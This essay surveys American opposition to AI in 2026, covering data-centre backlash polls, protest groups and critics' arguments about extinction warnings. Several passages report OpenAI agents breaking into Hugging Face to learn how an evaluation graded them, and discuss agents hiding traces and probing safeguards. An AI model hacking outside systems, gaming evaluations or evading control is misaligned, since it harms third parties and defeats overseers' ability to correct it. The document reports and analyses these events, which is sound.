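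Votes are even stronger evidence, because a voter who chooses a candidate because of AI may have to accept that candidate's position on taxes or abortion. AI already affects American elections, but mostly for reasons other than extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how candidates for governor in 2026 turned against data centres because voters were angry about electricity bills, water use and the threat to jobs. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had welcomed data centres but imposed strict new requirements on them while facing an opponent who campaigned on halting them. The article doesn't mention extinction among the voters' grievances.

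That could change quickly. Jain compares opinion on AI with opinion on abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The Argument's poll hints at the same pattern for AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's team considers most exposed to AI. If people react mainly to harm they can see, a deadly accident involving AI could make extinction a political issue within weeks, even if hardly anyone changed their estimate of how likely it is.

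## What do organised opponents of AI object to?

Most organised opposition to AI is about electricity, water, jobs, children or corporate power. A few groups, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, exist because their founders fear extinction, and their marches are small. But no pollster seems to have asked opponents of AI whether they share that fear, so nobody knows how many do.

### Local campaigns against data centres

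Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, didn't know what a data centre was until they learned one was coming 300 yards from their home. It would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day. Bart Snyder sued to stop it and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. The Snyders call themselves "hard-core Republicans", but *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, quotes Bart as willing to "join forces" with anyone who opposes data centres.

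Campaigns like this have had more practical success than any other opposition to AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Many were probably only delayed, since *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found only about 88 outright cancellations since 2021. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres, according to Heatmap figures cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). New York's governor has ordered a one-year pause on new facilities.

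Nobody has counted the campaigners themselves. Polls measure how many people sympathise with them, but the results differ widely.

| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 | Support a local data centre | Oppose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May | 38% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 14% | 61% |
| Public First | August | 26% | 46% |

Gallup's high figure may partly reflect the lack of a middle answer option. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Annenberg survey let people say "neither" and still found 61% opposed. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI companies, is the only one of the four to find more supporters than opponents. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that support for building data centres across the United States fell from 65% of voters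 in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026.

In Milltown's poll of 6,872 registered voters, 49% supported a moratorium and 16% opposed it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Since only 34% opposed a data centre near their own home, at least 15% supported a moratorium without opposing a local project. In Clark and colleagues' March YouGov survey, 35% supported a national ban and 20% opposed it. Some opinions are confused, though, since about a tenth of the sample supported both some kind of ban and a data centre in their own county.

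Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll said they knew of a data centre near their home, and Axios concludes from this that most opposition doesn't come from neighbours. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the article doesn't report how many supporters knew of one. The question may also have missed people like the Snyders, who were fighting a data centre that hadn't been built yet.

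In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents of local data centers mentioned excessive use of resources when asked an open-ended question in April. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other purposes, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself, which Gallup doesn't break down further.

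These complaints have become more common. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that between January and August the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%.

### Are data centres a stand-in for AI?

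People may fight data centres because they can't fight AI directly, and their complaints about water might conceal deeper fears. Several polls give this idea some support. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) presents a poll that Public First conducted with a think tank that wants more data centres. When asked about data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 24% opposed building more of them in America, compared with 33% when asked about data centres for training AI models. Change Research found a smaller difference. Opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, although many people who read the second version probably thought of AI anyway.

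The University of Virginia's National Security Institute compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills in a randomised experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities on their own merits, but "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large" when they evaluate data centres.

A Harvard survey from November 2025 suggests otherwise. Its designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. The two findings could both be right, because opinion changed a lot between the studies.

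The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) provides the best evidence against the stand-in theory. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, so growing hostility to AI can't easily explain the rise. People who never used AI were also much more pessimistic about it than heavy users (54% against 29%), but the two groups opposed local data centres almost equally (64% and 60%). If people opposed data centres mainly because of their views on AI, the two groups should have differed much more on data centres.

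Dislike of AI therefore probably adds to the opposition without being its main cause. Those who do object to AI may not be worried about extinction. In a June poll, AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would keep out one that came with safety guardrails. Voters could want guardrails because they worry about rogue AI, fake videos or children using chatbots.

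### Environmental groups, workers and parents

Environmental groups raise much the same objections as local campaigns, but nationally. In December 2025 Food & Water Watch and more than 230 state and local groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. In their letter, quoted in Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* (2025), they blame the expansion of data centres for fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. They also say AI is causing job losses, social instability and economic concentration. The quoted passages don't mention extinction.

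Many people sympathise with these groups. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in September 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. Only about 30% were as concerned about meat production or air travel. About six in ten supported limits on the number of new data centres.

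Creative workers mainly object that AI companies use their work without permission and then sell a substitute for it. In November 2026 nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after it celebrated a student with an AI-generated poster. The student pictured said he didn't want to be "in AI" and feared that companies would train models on his image. Ash Emka, a poet who helped organise the walkout, told WSHU she was "terrified" because companies could take her ideas and repurpose them (*New Haven students walk out over AI*, 2026). She also feared for the environment and wanted the school to commission posters from its own students.

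Unions' demands depend on the trade. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association summed up its position as "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Construction unions may want the opposite of what environmental groups want, because data centres provide well-paid work. A union's total membership is a poor guide to how many workers oppose AI, since people join unions for many other reasons.

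Parents' groups worry about what chatbots do to children, especially since the suicides that the press reported in 2025. They mostly want protections for minors, which companies could provide without halting the development of more powerful models. A parent who blames a company for a child's death can want it regulated without having a view on superintelligence. The groups' total membership is unknown, but many people share their worry. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, children's safety online had the second-worst rating, better than privacy but worse than jobs.

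### The populist right and religious conservatives

On the right, the main complaint is that a few technology companies are gaining power over ordinary people without answering to anyone. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, says companies have introduced AI without clarity, transparency or accountability. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, warns of a concentration of "capital, information, and political power without precedent". Brookings quotes him alongside a very similar warning from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

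Religious conservatives are more likely to describe AI as a moral danger. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became involved after hearing that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He now speaks about AI at other churches and has helped write educational materials for faith leaders. He wants "common-sense regulation" of AI, not its abolition.

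The conservative group Humans First is harder to classify. The Miami Herald reports that it was spun out of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Yet its chair, the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, says she got involved because of social media, which she calls a "monster", and too little regulation. The group's origins suggest that some of the people behind it care about extinction, but are weak evidence of what its supporters care about.

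### Groups founded on fear of extinction

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and keeps to lawful protest. Its American organisation grew from five active city groups in 2025 to 30, according to the Miami Herald. The group in Boise, Idaho, has 10 volunteers and a petition with 500 signatures. If Boise is typical, the 30 groups have about 300 volunteers in total.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two activists who had met through PauseAI, founded Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience. The group demands a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence rather than a pause. Morgan (2026) describes how members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and how Reichstadter, after leaving the group, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's. Stop AI once displayed a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All", but under a new leader elected in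 autumn 2025 it began to talk about other harms as well. ControlAI, based in London, also fears extinction from superintelligence but concentrates on lobbying politicians.

Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has organised the most prominent marches. The group first asked the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others did the same (Financial Express, *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). By November 2026 it was asking governments instead. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that marchers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

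Organised opponents of AI explicitly raise extinction, among other objections. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes protesters chalking "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement in September. Participants also complained about data centres' energy use, and at the July march they cited rents and job cuts alongside existential risk.

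### How many people turn up?

Reports of the same march often disagree on turnout. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) counted "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic, where the 21 March 2026 march began. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. More people may have joined along the route, or one of the counts may be wrong.

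The July march drew more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, or about 400, according to the Financial Express. Hunter (2026), who photographed the march, wrote only of "hundreds" in *Photos*. A September rally drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

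| Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, 2026 | Day | Lowest report | Highest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Saturday | Dozens | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | Saturday | More than 200 | About 400 |
| 17 September | Thursday | About two dozen | Dozens |
| 14 November | Saturday | About 150 | About 150 |

The September march took place nine days after Coxon's resignation, when extinction was in the headlines, but it was on a weekday. The November march is a better test of whether the warnings raised turnout, and it was still smaller than July's. The warnings therefore don't seem to have brought out many more protesters in San Francisco, though in November the group also held protests in about 20 other cities, including one of around 100 people in Paris.

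A single dispute over a data centre can attract as many people. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, hundreds of residents went to one city council meeting to oppose data centres in a redevelopment plan, and the council dropped them. That count comes from *The People Have Spoken* by Food & Water Action, which campaigns against data centres and may have overstated it. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members over a data centre. The walkout at the New Haven arts school was also larger than the San Francisco march held that month.

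But turnout also depends on whether people expect protest to work. A council can drop a local project the same evening, whereas a march past OpenAI's office is unlikely to produce a treaty between the United States and China, so someone who fears extinction may reasonably decide not to march. The small marches therefore show that the organised movement against extinction is small, but not that few people share its beliefs.

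### Why a group's message doesn't reveal its members' beliefs

People often join groups whose founders had different fears from their own. Jack Gardner, a rock musician, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, so he and his wife Cathryn, a school band teacher, started PauseAI's Boise branch to call for legislation. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every PauseAI member fears extinction, or that nobody in a local data centre campaign does.

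The "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026 shows how far a group's message can differ from what participants talk about. The organiser, Irreplaceable, wants to freeze AI development until the public has a say in it. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group. The event page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, names more than 20 partners, from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race. The page also features Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans, and an OpenAI researcher's view that AI "might kill everyone".

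Participants in several cities gave reasons other than extinction. At Florida A&M University, students talked about surveillance and AI systems that reject job applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Colorado, organisers talked about climate change, data centres and computing graduates who couldn't find work, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. In San Francisco, where about two dozen people came, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Journalists quoted only a few participants at each site, so others may have been worried about extinction.

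Technology companies have dismissed the backlash as paranoia spread by "doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity. There is a little truth in this, because some of the organisations that newcomers find, including PauseAI and the nonprofit that persuaded Grayston, have received money from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. But the label makes no sense to many opponents. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, told the New York Times that she had been called many things in her work, "but doomers is a new one".

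### How many opponents fear extinction?

In the Heatmap poll that Masley cites, very few opponents of data centres gave reasons connected with AI safety. The poll doesn't answer this question, though, because it has the same weakness as the UCL question about researchers' main worry. A farmer who opposes a data centre because it could drain his pond may also think that AI could kill everyone, but he has no reason to say so when a pollster asks about the data centre.

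The reasons people give for their opposition can depend on how they are asked. National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 Americans in June. Opponents of data centers most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" to explain their position. But when the institute listed five factors, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had influenced them. AI therefore influenced most opponents to some extent, though few wrote about it. The institute didn't ask what bothered them about AI.

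The same survey asked people who didn't support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. The median suggests that money could settle many of their objections. Someone who fears extinction might still accept the rebate, though, because one more data centre would hardly change the risk.

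Separate polls can set limits on the share of data centre opponents who also see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. In the Annenberg survey, 61% of Americans opposed a local data centre. In Politico's poll two months later, 63% saw that level of risk. Because these figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of Americans must belong to both groups if both polls are accurate and opinion didn't change in between. That is 39% of those who oppose a local data centre, but the true share could be as high as 100%.

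The limits are much less useful under a stricter test, which counts only the 37% of Americans in the Politico poll who saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain. Between none and about 60% of data centre opponents could be in that group. If the two opinions are unrelated, the share is 37%, as in the whole population.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres, and left-wing voters are somewhat more likely to see a risk of destruction, which suggests a slight connection between the two views. But if party were the only link, it would raise the share of opponents who see at least a moderate risk by less than one percentage point.

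These figures all describe people who told a pollster that they oppose a data centre, most of whom have probably never been to a protest. The opponents who attend council meetings could be more worried about extinction than the average opponent, or so focused on a local dispute that they have hardly thought about it.

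## Why do some critics of AI reject warnings of extinction?

Many opponents of AI never mention extinction, but some prominent critics have considered the warnings and reject them. They say that the warnings are advertising for AI companies, that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, that the real danger is concentrated wealth and power, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Only the claim that AI will spread slowly and stay under control bears directly on whether it could end humanity. The other three are about who gains from the warnings and what deserves attention first, so they could all be true even if the risk of extinction were real.

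### Are the warnings advertising?

On 1 October 2026, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She thinks they are lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. On this view, a company that says its product might kill everyone is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful and that only its makers understand it well enough to be in charge.

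Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball adds that interviewers treat outside critics as token sceptics but believe industry insiders whether they promise paradise or doom, since both stories make the technology sound awesome.

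Neither woman seems to have changed her mind since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both warn against the hype about superintelligence in t3n's German report *Superintelligenz oder Hype* (2026). In November Gebru discussed the subject again with the podcaster Gil Duran. In *The real danger of AI* (2026), Duran asks whether the whole apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme "to seize natural resources and consolidate power".

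Some people in technology and finance agree. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research team Google Brain, called the September warnings a "wave of PR", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. The investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have no lasting advantage over their competitors, so "they're trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation" that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

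Eisman thinks the companies want government regulation, while Gebru thinks they want to avoid it. Different companies may want different things. Schneier on Security describes how political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the "AI safety" issue in a New York primary, and concludes that marketing explains both sides better than principle does. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as marketing, it is hard to say how a sincere company could prove that it is sincere.

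The best reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing is that they are bad for business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, just as Anthropic and OpenAI needed fast growth to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public. "If it's a marketing attempt," it says, "it's a massive failure." This doesn't quite rule out marketing, because marketing campaigns can backfire. The reply is also more convincing for employees who resign than for chief executives, who may gain from looking responsible. Even the employees may benefit, since Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can get book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

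The ESPAI results are stronger evidence that the fear is sincere, because university researchers, most of whom have no AI product to sell, gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as industry researchers. Some critics of the warnings also accept that insiders mean what they say. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's timeline but defends him against attacks on his character and credits him with revealing what people at the two companies think. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* scorns insiders' probability estimates but warns left-leaning critics that "I don't buy it" is too easy a response.

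A company can also profit from a true warning. A firm that sells burglar alarms benefits when people fear burglary, so a sensible customer would check the crime figures before believing its brochure, but wouldn't conclude that there are no burglars. Likewise, the advertising argument is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their products, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous those products are.

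### Will AI spread slowly and stay under control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do address the danger itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay from which the University College London team borrowed the phrase, compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its largest effects to take decades.

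Narayanan set out an argument against warnings of extinction in a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* First the underlying models improve, then companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send electric power wherever it was needed, and so reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. If AI follows the same path, governments and companies will have time to notice problems and correct them.

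This is a good argument against predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI system doesn't need wide adoption to escape from the company testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that slow adoption protects against every risk. In May 2026, they explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their view of AI's effect on jobs depends on the speed of adoption, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

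Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

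They still think the framework is right, and the break-in changed their view of AI companies more than their view of AI. They think OpenAI could have prevented it with known methods of control, meaning safeguards outside the model. They expect extra money to do more good if it goes to control than to alignment, which changes the model itself. They also count the incident as evidence that dangers appear gradually, because the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

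People who fear loss of control draw the opposite lesson from the same events. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* agrees that the incidents did little damage but says that we can't count on this in future, and that a global catastrophe could happen within the next one to ten years. Both readings fit the incidents, since we would expect early, clumsy failures whether society will have time to learn from small accidents or the accidents are about to get worse. A better test would be whether companies still catch such behaviour promptly once their agents are better at hiding it.

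AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the original essay's claims, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. The objection about control is the most serious. Safeguards that can contain an agent today may fail against a more capable one, and an agent trying to get around them will keep looking for gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, saying that control will keep up with AI only if companies invest much more in it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can happen, but they also admit that they overestimated companies' precautions, which is a reason for less optimism.

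In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events or at persuasion. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (May 2026), argues that events have proved these predictions wrong or soon will. Such errors don't refute the argument about slow adoption, but they suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how capable AI would become, not only in hacking but in other fields.

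Narayanan also allows for an exception. In his July talk he said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the continuity with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". In November the evaluation group METR published a study of Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes it as finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. A doubled rate isn't in itself a break with the past, but the people who most fear extinction mostly expect it to come through such a break.

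The two sides may disagree less in substance than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on other outcomes. A researcher could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still give extinction a 5% chance, as many of ESPAI's optimists did. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad people are researching them.

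Some critics of AI also object to calling it "normal", as Watters (2026) does in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education. Someone who wants schools to reject AI has little use for a theory that treats its spread as slow but ordinary.

### Is concentrated power the real danger?

In an essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They write that American companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres this year, but the market for business software alone is about twice that size, and AI companies also want the money that now goes to designers, managers, lawyers, teachers and doctors. Schneier and Sanders argue that as AI companies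 take over more of the economy, they can spend more on elections and lobbying, which helps them keep their share of it.

Schneier and Sanders think that fear of superintelligence helps the companies do this. They say OpenAI and Anthropic both "profit from the mystique" because arguments about how to control an almighty machine distract voters from the question of who owns it. They want governments to tax AI computing, limit corporate money in politics and build AI systems under public control. Their essay appeared on 9 July, twelve days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so we can't tell from it whether the break-in changed their minds.

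They rank concentrated power as a greater danger than loss of control. To show that, they would need a reason to think that loss of control is unlikely or would do less harm, and the essay gives none. Concentrated power is already visible, which is a good reason to act on it now, but that doesn't make it the larger danger.

Corporate power could also help cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. If a few companies are richer than most governments and are racing each other, nobody may be able to stop them from releasing a system they can't control. The study by Saeri and colleagues and February's survey of safety leaders both found that many specialists in AI risk share the worry about power.

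The two sides disagree more sharply about remedies. Letting only a few closely supervised companies build powerful AI is one way to reduce the danger, but it would make those companies more powerful. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues for spreading AI as widely as possible, partly so that people can defend themselves. The Hugging Face break-in gives his argument some support. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company had to use Chinese models against its attackers instead of the best American ones, because the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities.

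But Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". If a single system could kill everyone, giving everyone access to it would be reckless. His preference for wide access therefore depends on a low estimate of extinction risk, and the dangers of concentrated power are not evidence that the risk is low.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

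The most common of the four arguments, and the easiest to test, is that warnings of extinction are a distraction. Marcus says that a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse", while AI is already doing harm. Ng fears that the warnings could distract from practical safety work such as better testing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns of "drowning out the more sober public deliberation that the technology deserves".

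*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a more personal version of this complaint among AI ethics critics. People who spent their careers documenting how algorithms harm minorities struggled to get attention or funding. Some lost their jobs for raising the subject, often at companies that now invest heavily in preventing a rogue superintelligence. Bender's explanation in 2023 was that members of the elite are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

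Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about both catastrophic and immediate dangers.

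The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Emma Hoes probably wasn't hoping to vindicate the people who warn of extinction, since she called their fear "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results on social media, in a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

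The three experiments found no distraction effect on individuals, which is strong evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. If each experiment had an equal share of the participants and divided them evenly into three or four groups, each group had between 900 and 1,200 people. With groups that size, the experiments would usually detect a fall of six or seven percentage points in the share of people worried about, say, bias, but could easily miss a fall of two points.

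The experiments also can't show whether months of warnings about extinction would gradually make other harms seem trivial. They measured people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines, which is very different from living through the autumn of 2026, when extinction was in the news for weeks. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

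A more important limitation is that most critics who make this argument are worried about institutions. A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of bias, but a newspaper's front page, a legislative committee's hearings and a foundation's annual budget are all limited. If a committee devotes its only AI hearing of the spring to superintelligence, it can't use that hearing to examine facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators, funders or editors, so the strongest version of the argument remains untested.

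Warnings of extinction could also lead institutions to pay more attention to AI's other harms. They may persuade a committee to hold its first hearing on AI, where someone then raises facial recognition. 80,000 Hours reports that the Hugging Face break-in led to questions from Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures by two other companies. Some of these responses could help people who care only about security or corporate accountability. A researcher could test which effect is larger by counting hearings, grants and news stories about bias, surveillance and labour in AI before and after September 2026, and comparing the change with that for the same subjects outside AI. If critics are right, the AI stories and grants should have fallen by more.

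Schneier and Sanders also make a distraction argument, but about the fight over data centres, which they think obscures the larger question of corporate power. Anyone who thinks their own concern deserves more attention can make the same argument, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence each time someone does.

### Is it a false choice?

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that the conflict between people who care about present harms and people who fear extinction is largely a stereotype. It appeared after a bitter public dispute over the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The paper points out that people in both groups want to tackle competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that most think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough. Some of the hostility comes from different expectations about conversation. When AI safety researchers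 attended ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI, the researchers thought they were having an ordinary discussion, but the people they questioned felt interrogated.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, recently resigned because he had decided that "the current path is unacceptable". According to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk. He thinks OpenAI is careless even about ordinary dangers, and someone who fears extinction has no reason to dispute that.

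Several policies address both present and future harms, so supporting them doesn't require choosing between the two. Gebru objects to companies trying to escape liability, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. The Persuasion article that describes the panic as misguided also calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" the most powerful systems. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions whether AI has motives of its own but says that governments must deal with the damage it can do, since "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Testing whether a model will break into other companies' computers is useful whether the motive would be the model's own or that of a criminal using it.

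People who agree on these measures can still disagree about whether they are enough. Mark Zuckerberg also supports liability, but he argues that liability and competition already give companies enough reason to be careful, so nobody needs to coordinate a slowdown. Someone who fears extinction would reply that nobody would be left to receive damages.

The paper on binary thinking also identifies a real difference of opinion. People on the safety side generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This difference matters little for liability or outside testing, which are worthwhile on either view, but much more for measures with serious downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic interventions against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI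 turns out to be normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. The Persuasion article warns that they would deprive us of new vaccines and other protection against disasters unrelated to AI.

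## Does disagreement among researchers count against a pause?

Disagreement among experts about the danger of AI isn't enough to rule out a pause. Opponents often say that governments shouldn't impose something so expensive while experts disagree, but even a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify an expensive precaution. Supporters still have to show that a pause would remove enough of the risk to be worth its cost.

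Bloomberg's editors came close to making the no-consensus argument in October 2026. Their editorial, which appeared as The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), calls extinction scenarios "far from an expert consensus" and cites the International AI Safety Report among its evidence. It doesn't mention a pause, but recommends milder steps such as outside audits and clearer liability. Sara Hooker, who called existential risk a "fringe topic" in 2023, goes further. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* she asks why people aren't "anchored to the evidence", and she also dismisses a slowdown. The full argument runs as follows:

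1. Governments should impose something as costly as a pause only if experts broadly agree that the disaster it would prevent is likely.
2. Experts do not broadly agree that AI is likely to cause extinction.
3. So governments should not impose a pause.

The second premise is true. Even in ESPAI, only one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. The first premise is much weaker. Suppose engineers inspect a dam above a town, and the median engineer puts the chance of a collapse this winter at 5%. Hardly anyone in the town would insist on keeping the water high until the engineers agreed that a collapse was likely. Bloomberg's editors accept that "risks, even unlikely ones, should be taken seriously".

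Some critics assume that the case for a ban depends on near-certain doom. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the blogger Gyges describes his opponents' argument as saying that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is to ban it. Gyges rejects the premise and infers that the conclusion is wrong too. That doesn't follow, because a much smaller risk might also justify a ban.

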